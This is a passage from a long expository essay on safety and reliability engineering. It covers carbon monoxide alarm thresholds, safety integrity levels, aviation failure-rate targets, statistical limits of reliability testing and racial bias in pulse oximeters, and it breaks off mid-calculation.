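Some people may come to harm at these levels. Kidde's *What are the carbon monoxide levels that will sound the alarm* warns that concentrations below 30 ppm may affect the health of people with existing conditions. Kidde sells alarms and so has an interest in the warning, but it is plausible, since a person whose heart already gets too little oxygen is less able to tolerate a further loss. A manual on ManualsOnline likewise reassures only "average, healthy adults" about 20 minutes at 100 ppm.

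An alarm that meets the standard is still far better than none. UL Standards & Engagement cites Commission investigations in which 94 percent of carbon monoxide deaths happened where there was no alarm, and a survey in which 45 percent of homes had none. If the two figures describe the same homes, the death rate without an alarm is about 19 times the rate with one. Other causes, such as older boilers in the homes without alarms, may explain part of that gap.

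### Missed detections and false alarms

An alarm can fail by staying silent when there is danger (a missed detection) or by sounding when there is none (a false alarm). A properly adjusted gas stove can produce 5 to 15 ppm of carbon monoxide, so an alarm set to 10 ppm would go off in many kitchens during cooking.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 homes each have an alarm that sounds as soon as its reading passes a single threshold. In one year, 100 of these homes have a dangerous leak. Their highest readings of the year follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 ppm and a standard deviation of 20 ppm. In the other 99,900 homes, the mean is 20 ppm and the standard deviation is 10 ppm.

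| Threshold (ppm) | Leaks missed, out of 100 | Homes with a false alarm | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 7 | 135 | 41% |
| 70 | 31 | 0 | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 50 ppm prevents false alarms in more than 15,000 households but misses six more leaks. No change in the threshold reduces both false alarms and missed leaks. A missed leak can kill, which is a reason to choose the lowest setting, but at 30 ppm only one alarm in 160 is genuine. After a false alarm, householders may take the battery out, as many do with smoke alarms, which would leave them with no warning of a real leak.

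Separating the two groups of readings more clearly reduces both missed leaks and false alarms. If a better sensor halved both standard deviations, a threshold of 50 ppm would miss about one leak in 740 and cause almost no false alarms. The waiting times in UL 2034 have a similar effect. A blocked flue and a newly lit stove might both push the reading to 70 ppm, but only the flue is likely to keep it there for an hour. The standard also includes a test in which the alarm must ignore other household gases and vapours.

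UL has changed what counts as a failure over the years. It revised its alarm standard in 1995 over concerns about the alarms' stability, and again in 1998 after comments from the gas industry and others (UL, 2005). From 1 October 1998, an alarm had to stay silent at 30 ppm for 30 days and at 70 ppm for an hour. A more sensitive alarm, perhaps one designed for frail customers, would fail the test.

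### When the specification is wrong

A device that fails its specification may still serve its purpose, and the reverse can also happen. In March 1999 UL bought about 70 carbon monoxide alarms in shops, installed them in the homes of its staff and tested them twelve times over the following years. UL's *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Field Study* reports that the vast majority responded within the required times at 70, 150 and 400 ppm, while a few responded slightly early or late. Those few had technically failed the standard, but UL judged that every one would still have warned a householder in time. However, UL was assessing its own standard, and the sample was small.

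The opposite case, in which an accident happens although every part does what its specification required, is more dangerous. In December 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander was descending when its landing legs unfolded and, as expected, sent spurious signals. The engineers who wrote the onboard software had been told that such signals would mean touchdown, so the software shut down the engines, and the spacecraft fell and crashed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses the loss as an example of this kind of accident in *Engineering a Safer World*.

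A simpler case adapts an example from IEC (2022), an overview of safety standards by the International Electrotechnical Commission. A valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. Suppose corrosion has weakened the vessel and it bursts at 2.5 bar. The valve was never required to open, so its record stays perfect, and testing it at 2.6 bar would not reveal the problem.

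Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. The overview cites *Out of control* (2003), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive published a study of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. The study traced 44 percent of the incidents (about 15) mainly to the specification, and 15 percent to design and implementation. The exact share means little because the sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, but wrong specifications were the largest group by a wide margin.

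Engineers disagree about whether a wrong specification counts as a failure. The IEC classes it as a "systematic" failure, meaning one caused by a mistake rather than by wear. For Leveson, a component that does what its specification required has not failed, however bad the result. The two sides may only have different requirements in mind. The Lander's software met its own requirements, but the spacecraft did not land intact, so the loss would count toward a failure rate for the mission but not one for the software.

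### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Leveson concludes more broadly that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant can make its product every day for years while leaking poison into the surrounding air. The plant is reliable, because its required function is to make chemicals, but unsafe.

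A system can also be safe without being reliable. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks may delay trains every week without ever causing a collision. Leveson also mentions operators who prevented an accident by ignoring a written procedure, which made them unreliable by the standard of following procedures. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, operators who followed their instructions contributed to the accident.

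Safety and reliability can conflict. The most effective protections against the accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to go off when its owner wants it to. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

The leaking plant arguably looks reliable only because its required function is incomplete. If the function is defined as making chemicals *without releasing toxins*, every leak is a failure. Leveson's separation of an organisation's mission from the constraints on it therefore depends partly on how the function is defined. Redefining the function would not have helped with the Mars Polar Lander, because nobody wrote the missing requirement until the loss of the spacecraft had shown the need for it. An engineer who multiplied together the reliabilities of the legs, software and engines, as Lusser did for missiles,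 would have calculated a reassuringly high reliability for the lander.

Leveson's shipping example is less convincing. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Leveson argues that those who planned the harbour, the timetable and the ship each decided "reliably" on the information they had. But the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, which is a failure on almost any definition.

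Reliability and safety are much more closely related when the required function is protective. An emergency valve that seldom works, for example, leaves the plant unprotected. Ladkin and Littlewood point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) that "safety integrity", a term used in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety equipment, means the reliability of a safety function.

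### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 covers equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, railway signalling and the guards on machinery. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level has a range of acceptable failure rates, and SIL 4 is the most demanding.

There are two sets of bands because some equipment operates only on demand and some runs continuously. HSE's *Control systems* puts the boundary at one demand a year. The first set uses the probability of failure on demand for equipment with fewer demands than that, and the second uses the failure rate per hour for equipment with more demands or in continuous use. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the first set, and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the second.

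| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The figures in the columns are nearly equivalent at the boundary, though they look far apart. A valve that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 100 fails about once in 100 years, or once in roughly 900,000 hours.

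The level for a particular function depends on how bad the accident would be. Engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the function, and the company or its regulator decides how often it would tolerate it. The function then has to satisfy

probability of failure on demand ≤ tolerable frequency / unprotected frequency.

Suppose a vessel without a relief valve would burst once in ten years and kill one person, and the company will tolerate this once in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most one demand in 500, which is SIL 2. If the vessel stood beside a canteen and could kill twenty people, the company might tolerate a burst only once in 50,000 years. The same valve could then fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which is SIL 3. The difficult part is choosing the tolerable frequency, which IEC bases on "the current values of society".

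All these rates count only dangerous failures. If a valve opens when it shouldn't and stops production for a day, that failure doesn't count against its SIL. The SIL therefore limits missed detections but not false alarms, so a factory manager who cares about both needs a second figure for false alarms.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures with enough use. If 10,000 machines run all year, each with a continuous SIL 2 function, they accumulate 87.6 million hours and may have between 9 and 88 dangerous failures a year. At SIL 4, the same machines would have at most about one.

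The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. Voting on its successor closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The 2025 draft still has a table of targets for each mode, according to the contents list in iTeh's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*.

### One in a billion

Aviation ties acceptable failure rates to severity more openly. Under section 25.1309 of the US rules for large passenger aircraft, the more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance on the rule, gives numbers for how rare.

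| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. It concluded that a new aircraft should have fewer than one per ten million hours from that cause. To avoid adding up every hazard, it assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

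(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000.

So the famous number is based on one observed order of magnitude, one rough estimate and one round assumption. If an aircraft had 300 such failures, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times what the authority intended.

The FAA does not treat a calculated rate of one in a billion as sufficient. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. A manufacturer whose calculation shows one in a billion still does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen. However, under the guidance, a calculated rate up to three times higher still counts as "on the order of" one in a billion. The calculation also excludes the probability of mistakes by pilots or mechanics, which the FAA considers infeasible to quantify at present.

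One failure in a billion hours is one in 114,000 years for a single aircraft that never lands, but failures are more frequent across a fleet. If 20,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would fly 60 million hours in total, and a single type of catastrophic failure at the limit would occur about once in 17 years. If each aircraft had 100 such types, all at the limit, there would be six accidents a year. Passengers who hear "one in a billion" are unlikely to have six crashes a year in mind. However, the FAA writes that its values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate, and the figure of six assumes that every system is as bad as the guidance allows.

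### Who decides how many failures are acceptable

Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail, but their training does not tell them what failure rate is acceptable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the physicist Alvin Weinberg's word "trans-scientific" for such questions, which involve ethics and politics as well as data. Regulators have settled them in three main ways.

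An absolute rate, such as the aviation target, is set in advance and is the same for every manufacturer. Aviation authorities set the rate for aircraft. Under IEC 61508, a committee sets the bands, and companies or regulators choose the tolerable risk, which determines which band applies. One objection to a fixed hourly rate is that it permits more accidents as use grows. Another is that the rate may not suit the technology it is applied to. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to use one in a billion for small electric aircraft that carry passengers over cities, although the figure came from an estimate about large airliners with perhaps 100 ways to fail.

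A second approach requires a new system to be no worse than what it replaces. French rules for railways and metros work this way, as does the US Food and Drug Administration when it clears a medical device as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Regulators then don't have to decide how many deaths are tolerable in principle. When the British authority set the aviation target, it also started from the accident rate of aircraft then in service.

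Critics object that a bad predecessor sets a low bar. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the FDA's procedure, partly because nobody had properly assessed many of the older devices for safety and effectiveness. Comparing totals can also hide a transfer of risk. A new train may be no worse overall if it kills more track workers but fewer passengers. Somebody must also choose the predecessor, and that choice is disputed for driverless cars. The candidates include the average human driver and a sober, attentive one.

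British law takes a third approach and requires employers to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. An employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, a test that comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Suppose a shut-off valve would cut the yearly chance of a death from one in 200 to one in 1,000 over a 20-year life, preventing 0.08 deaths on average. If the employer values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £160,000. The employer would probably have to fit a valve that costs £300,000, which is less than twice the benefit, but could decline to fit one that costs £10 million.

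Unlike a fixed target, this rule keeps up the pressure to improve after a plant has reached a respectable rate. Its critics object to putting a price on a life and to the lack of a numerical definition of "grossly". The employer makes the first calculation, and a court may examine it only after someone has died. The European Commission argued before the European Court of Justice that the qualification was too lenient on employers, and lost in 2007. The rule also has a drawback for buyers, because a plant can satisfy it at almost any failure rate if improvement is expensive enough. HSE therefore combines it with upper limits, such as a one in 1,000 yearly risk of death for a worker, beyond which employers normally cannot use cost to justify the risk.

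A strong objection to absolute rates is that very low ones are hard to support with evidence. In *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in software safety, wrote that when an organisation argues that it has met its target of well below one accident per million hours, he and his colleagues look for mistakes in the argument and "inevitably succeed". He advised developers to stop claiming such low rates for software, because neither testing nor careful development can support them.

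## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

Ladkin's advice to stop claiming very low failure rates for software is based on arithmetic that applies to every product. A device that fails once in a million uses will almost certainly get through a thousand trials without failing, and one that fails once in 50,000 uses probably will too, so a thousand trials without a failure aren't enough to distinguish them.

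### The rule of three

Suppose engineers trigger a relief valve n times and it opens every time. As with the car starter, the chance of such a clean run of independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure on demand. To find the highest p that the result leaves plausible, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

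p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 60 times without a particular complication can be 95 percent confident only that the risk of that complication is no more than 5 percent.

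For smaller samples or other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence and 0.1 for 90 percent. Its example is the cancer drug cisplatin, which permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 percent of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take an additional protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the limit at 90 percent confidence is 28 percent, which is just below 31 percent and so suggests that the treatment helps. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6.

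| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

A test rig that simulates one demand a minute would complete 30,000 demands in three weeks. A single unit would need about 342,000 years to accumulate three billion hours. Even a fleet of 20,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 50 years without a failure of the kind in question. These are the shortest possible tests because they assume no failures. If the valve fails once, the engineers need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and if it fails twice, they need about 63,000.

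"95 percent confidence" means that a valve with a p above the limit would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It is easy to misread as a 95 percent probability that p is below the limit. But if a factory makes almost nothing but bad valves, most of those that pass may still be bad ones that passed by chance.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic to flight control software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. That is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour, and software that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. With ten units on test at once, the first failure would come after about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 units after 114 years. A single failure is a poor basis for an estimate, so a proper test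 would have to last even longer.

Programmers can use their debugging records to estimate the reliability of a program's latest version without testing it at length. They test the program until it fails, repair it and test it again, and the failures usually become rarer with each repair. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the record of these failures and extrapolates it to the latest version.

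Butler and Finelli fitted curves to data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the fitted curve divides it by about four with every repair. If the software handles ten inputs a second for ten hours, the probability per input must be below about three in a million billion. The curve reaches that level once programmers have removed 23 bugs. The 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 100 trillion inputs, so finding it by testing at the speed of normal operation would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All six figures assume that the curves still hold far beyond the data.

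Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them brings smaller improvements. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in some 5,000 years of use. For safety equipment, Littlewood considers it even more serious that the last repair may have introduced a new fault, because nobody can tell from the earlier record how bad that fault is. He recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the time it has run without failure since the repair.

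### Three versions and a vote

Aircraft designers protect against hardware failure by installing several copies of a component, and they could try the same with software. Three teams write separate programs to one specification, and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Engineers could test each version to one in a million, then calculate the much lower combined rate instead of testing for it directly.

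The calculation requires the versions of a program to fail independently, and Butler and Finelli found no way to establish that they do. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1 percent. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent versions would have.

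Programmers make similar mistakes, but Littlewood points out that versions can fail together even if the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but in this example they do so once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

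Testing the versions together doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, which would imply a joint failure about once in ten billion hours if the versions failed independently. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours instead, a hundred-year test would have a better than 90 percent chance of showing none. The engineers would conclude that the versions were independent, and their estimate would be wrong by a factor of several hundred or more. Experiments indicate that extra versions improve reliability, but nobody can tell by how much in a particular system without a test as long as the one the engineers hoped to avoid.

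### What a clean record predicts

A buyer may care less about a limit on the failure rate than about whether the system will keep working. Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini answered this question in 1993 for a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance of such a record at a constant failure rate λ is exp(−λt₀). If every value of λ seemed equally plausible beforehand, each now deserves a weight in proportion to that chance. Averaging over λ gives the probability of a further t hours without failure:

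∫ exp(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ / ∫ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, the probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has a 91 percent chance of lasting another 100 hours and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million.

The result assumes that the assessor has no opinion about the failure rate λ before the test, which is not true of someone who has read the code or seen the same team's earlier products at work.

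### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods let an assessor use such knowledge. The assessor expresses it as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, then reweights each rate by how well it predicts the test results. Unlike classical confidence, the result is a probability that the system meets its target. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, which has to give a probability for every range of failure rates, however narrow.

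In 2011 a group including Littlewood introduced a way around this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs leads to the lowest confidence.

Take a protection system that must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Before any tests, an assessor is 75 percent confident that it achieves one in 100,000 and can't justify saying anything more. The worst prior that fits this belief puts 75 percent on exactly one in 100,000 and the other 25 percent just above one in 10,000, where the system misses its target by so little that tests have trouble exposing it. The odds in favour of the good system start at 3 to 1. Each clean demand multiplies them by

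(1 − 0.00001) / (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 1.00009.

To be 99 percent confident, the assessor needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes about 38,900 clean demands. With 90 percent confidence at the start, about 26,600 would be enough. The classical method needs 46,000 in both cases, so good evidence about the development saves a lot of testing, but the test is still long.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the required testing depends on the way a prior spreads probability within broad ranges. Under a prior that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will also succeed. They then keep only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges: below one in a million, from one in a million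 to one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that matches those three probabilities, the same claim needs 46,861 demands without a failure. If one demand fails during testing, the required number rises to 9,229 under the first prior and 52,320 under the least favourable one.

If an assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into only two ranges, the method gives a worst-case chance of future success of zero after a single failure, no matter how many successes were also observed. Salako and Muhammad argue that this is not too conservative, because a better result would rest on beliefs the assessor had not justified.

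Other statisticians think deliberate pessimism is a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious estimates can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a new valve probably fails once in 50,000 demands, but its record is too short to rule out one in 1,000. A plant manager who uses the pessimistic figure may keep an old valve known to fail once in 5,000. The objection is strong when someone has to choose between two risks, but weaker when a regulator has to decide whether a manufacturer has proved its case, because the manufacturer would benefit from an optimistic prior.

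### When the tests may not be independent

So far, each trial has been treated as independent evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider an assessor who slightly doubts this. The test rig might send only easy demands, for example, or the program that checks the answers might miss failures. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a system that fails with probability p has a 1 − p chance of passing all of them, whether there are ten or ten million.

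They found that with even a small doubt of this kind, the assessor's confidence rises at first during a long test and then falls towards zero, although the system never fails. A related study, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), works through the protection system described above, with its 75 percent confidence in a failure rate of one in 100,000. If the assessor also has a 1 percent suspicion that outcomes cluster, then by the study's formula, confidence in the target of one in 10,000 peaks at about 97.5 percent after 54,000 clean demands. It then drops to 91 percent at 200,000 demands and 34 percent at 500,000.

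A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about five times in 500,000. If it hasn't failed at all, a fault in the test rig starts to look like the better explanation. A few early failures can therefore help by showing that the rig can produce and detect failures, but each one also greatly increases the amount of testing required.

Confidence falls partly because the worst-case prior rules out a failure rate below one in 100,000. If the system is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all, a fault-free system would explain the lack of failures as well as a broken rig would, and confidence levels off instead of falling. The assumption of independence also causes little error early in a test, when the results with and without the doubt are close. For a long test, the practical remedy is to look for problems in the rig, for example by planting a known fault to see whether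 the rig catches it.

### Systems small enough to test

Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measuring software reliability is still sometimes practical, and that engineers who don't attempt it may make worse decisions. He describes a system that fails if a certain part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The part fails with probability one in 100,000 and the backup with probability one in 100. Engineers who have no figure for the program often enter an absurdly low one, such as 10⁻³¹, and then spend their effort on improving the part. If the evidence supports only one in 100 for the program, the program and its backup fail together with probability one in 10,000. That is ten times the part's probability of failure, so the engineers should improve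 the program or its backup first.

By Ashmore's figures, 4.61 million tests without a failure support a claim, with 99 percent confidence, that the failure probability is at most one in a million. His automated test rig ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a computer with 32 cores would finish in under eight minutes. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has only about 134 million possible inputs. The same computer could test all of them in less than four hours, which would make statistics unnecessary.

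Running test inputs faster than they arrive in use saves the most time for equipment that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the test that would take over a million years for flight control software takes 1.3 years. Tests of continuous control can't be shortened this way. For a failure rate of one in a million per hour, Ashmore's 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility". He doubts that any standard will ever require such measurements, because they suit only some programs.

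Littlewood describes a way to go somewhat beyond what tests can show. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a protection system with 100,000 lines of code, backed up by a much simpler hard-wired system. Suppose tests support a failure probability of one in 10,000 for the software, and analysis supports 99 percent confidence that the simple system has no design faults, though that confidence still depends on somebody's judgement. If the two uncertainties are independent, both systems fail together on at most one demand in a million. Independence is more plausible here than between two versions of a program, because a difficult demand may cause both versions to fail but wouldn't affect a system without faults.

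### Birds in the engine

A test measures reliability only in the conditions it reproduces. The software at Sizewell B had passed many tests before regulators licensed it, but the mix of test cases did not match the mix of demands it would face in the plant, so the regulators couldn't calculate a failure probability from the results. The experts settled on a probability of one in 1,000 instead of the one in 10,000 originally required, and engineers ran the long statistical test only after licensing.

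Matching the test to actual use is harder when the demand comes from nature. Before regulators approve a jet engine, its manufacturer fires dead birds into it from a compressed-air gun while it runs. The sociologist John Downer studied these trials in *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007). The test needs a set number, weight, speed and point of impact for the birds, but real flocks vary in all of these. It must also be repeatable, so that regulators can hold all manufacturers to the same standard. Blocks of gelatine would be more uniform than carcasses but less like birds. Downer argues that experts have to judge whether a test is close enough to reality, because the same question would arise about any experiment used to check it.

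On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of Canada geese shortly after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the pilots landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 accident report, each engine had taken in at least two geese weighing about 8 pounds (3.6 kg) each.

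Regulators had approved this type of engine under rules that required it to keep producing most of its thrust after swallowing several 1.5-pound birds. After swallowing a single 4-pound bird, it only had to shut down without catching fire or bursting. The test didn't cover the encounter over New York, so passing it was no evidence of what two geese would do to the engine. The second engine also provided less protection than a calculation assuming independent failures would suggest, because both engines flew into the same flock.

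The report also criticised the test for firing small and medium birds into an engine running at full speed, which was less strict than it looked. A fan turning more slowly, as it does in a climb, lets more of the bird into the engine's core, where the worst damage on Flight 1549 occurred. The Safety Board recommended testing at the lower speed, and in 2023 the FAA added a test in climb conditions to its rules.

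### How jetliners came to be so reliable

No manufacturer has flown an airliner for three billion hours before selling it. The aviation industry's 1992 software guidelines don't set a numerical failure rate, because the committee that wrote them found no estimation method it could trust. They prescribe careful development practices instead, but Littlewood objects that nobody has shown these practices are enough to achieve a failure rate of one in a billion. Yet airliners have been extremely reliable in service. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer asks how engineers achieved this reliability, and how they could have known about it in advance when no test could show it.

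Downer's answer is that engineers' knowledge of a new jetliner comes mostly from older ones. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for many millions of hours, and investigators study the accidents in detail. Engineers can then correct faults that no test had revealed and carry the corrections over to the next model. The tests before approval only check that a new aircraft resembles its predecessors closely enough for their record to apply. Downer's conclusion is discouraging for technologies such as nuclear reactors, because they have far fewer units in service and more varied designs, and society can't tolerate the kind of accidents that engineers learned from in aviation.

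By the rule of three, if one type of airliner flies 100 million hours without a certain catastrophic failure, its record supports a claimed rate of only about three in 100 million hours, which is still 30 times the target of one in a billion. To support a lower rate, engineers have to pool the hours of many types, and then they face the reference class problem of deciding which aircraft are similar enough to count.

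Littlewood gives more credit to the engineers' judgement. He takes the service record of recent airliners as evidence that competent engineers can make good assessments of a system before it flies. But he adds that equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996. That failure fits Downer's explanation at least as well. The rocket's guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a faster path, and a number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it.

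A weakness of Downer's answer is that people may recognise an important design change only after it has caused an accident. The Boeing 737 had been in service for half a century when Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, with new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Downer's defenders can reply that the software departed from the stable design, but regulators would have had to see that before approving the aircraft, and the long record of earlier 737s made it easier to miss.

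## Trusted technologies and the circumstances in which they fail

The Boeing 737's long record could not show how new software would behave. Even when a design stays the same, a good record can hide a blind spot, a circumstance in which a generally trusted technology fails much more often than its overall record suggests. For example, if a device fails once in 100 uses for 1 percent of its users and never for anyone else, its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. Pulse oximeters, smoke alarms, contraceptives, satellite navigation and airspeed probes all have well-documented blind spots.

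### Pulse oximeters and skin pigment

A pulse oximeter is a small device, often a finger clip, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less red light than haemoglobin without it. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse comes from that blood, while skin and bone account for most of the steady part. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, give the ratio that the device calculates:

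R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_IR / T_IR).

T is the average amount of light that gets through, and ΔT is its change over a pulse. The displayed saturation, SpO₂, is then

SpO₂ = C₁ − C₂ · R.

Manufacturers find the constants C₁ and C₂ by comparing R with blood samples from volunteers.

Dividing each change by its average cancels anything that dims all the light in the same proportion. Skin pigment would cancel too if each lamp emitted a single wavelength. But the light from an LED typically spreads over more than 20 nanometres, and melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly. Dark skin therefore shifts the red light towards longer wavelengths, where blood with and without oxygen looks more alike. R comes out too low and the displayed saturation too high. Benner and colleagues write that about 85 percent of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin, so the constants suit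 light skin. Calibrating on dark-skinned volunteers instead would give light-skinned patients readings that were too low.

In guidance from 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers test the accuracy of pulse oximeters on healthy volunteers who breathe air with less and less oxygen while technicians compare the readings with blood samples. The test should include at least ten volunteers and 200 pairs of measurements. At least two volunteers, or 15 percent if that is more, should have dark skin. For a finger clip, the root mean square error, which combines the average error with the scatter, should be no more than 3 percentage points at oxygen saturations from 70 to 100 percent.

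An oximeter can pass this test and still work badly on dark skin. Suppose its error is 2.5 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and 4 points for two dark-skinned ones. The figure for all ten is √(0.8 × 2.5² + 0.2 × 4²), or about 2.9 points, which is within the limit. Two dark-skinned volunteers are also too few to measure a difference between the groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of the evidence, quotes the FDA's acknowledgement that it did not recommend studies large enough to detect such a difference.

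Laboratory researchers had reported by 2005 that oximeters read too high in people with darker skin, but the bias attracted wide attention only in December 2020, when doctors published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood samples taken from the same patients within ten minutes of the readings. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88 percent when the oximeter showed 92 to 96 percent, a range that usually reassures hospital staff. At the University of Michigan Hospital, this happened in 11.7 percent of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients. In records from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent. The doctors used patients' stated race as a stand-in for skin colour, which varies widely within any racial group.

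The average bias behind these differences is small. Benner and colleagues use pooled results in which oximeters read 1.16 points too high for Black patients and 0.44 points too high for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a patient with a reading of 94 is really below 88 is

1 − Φ((94 − 88 − 1.16) / 4.48) ≈ 14 percent

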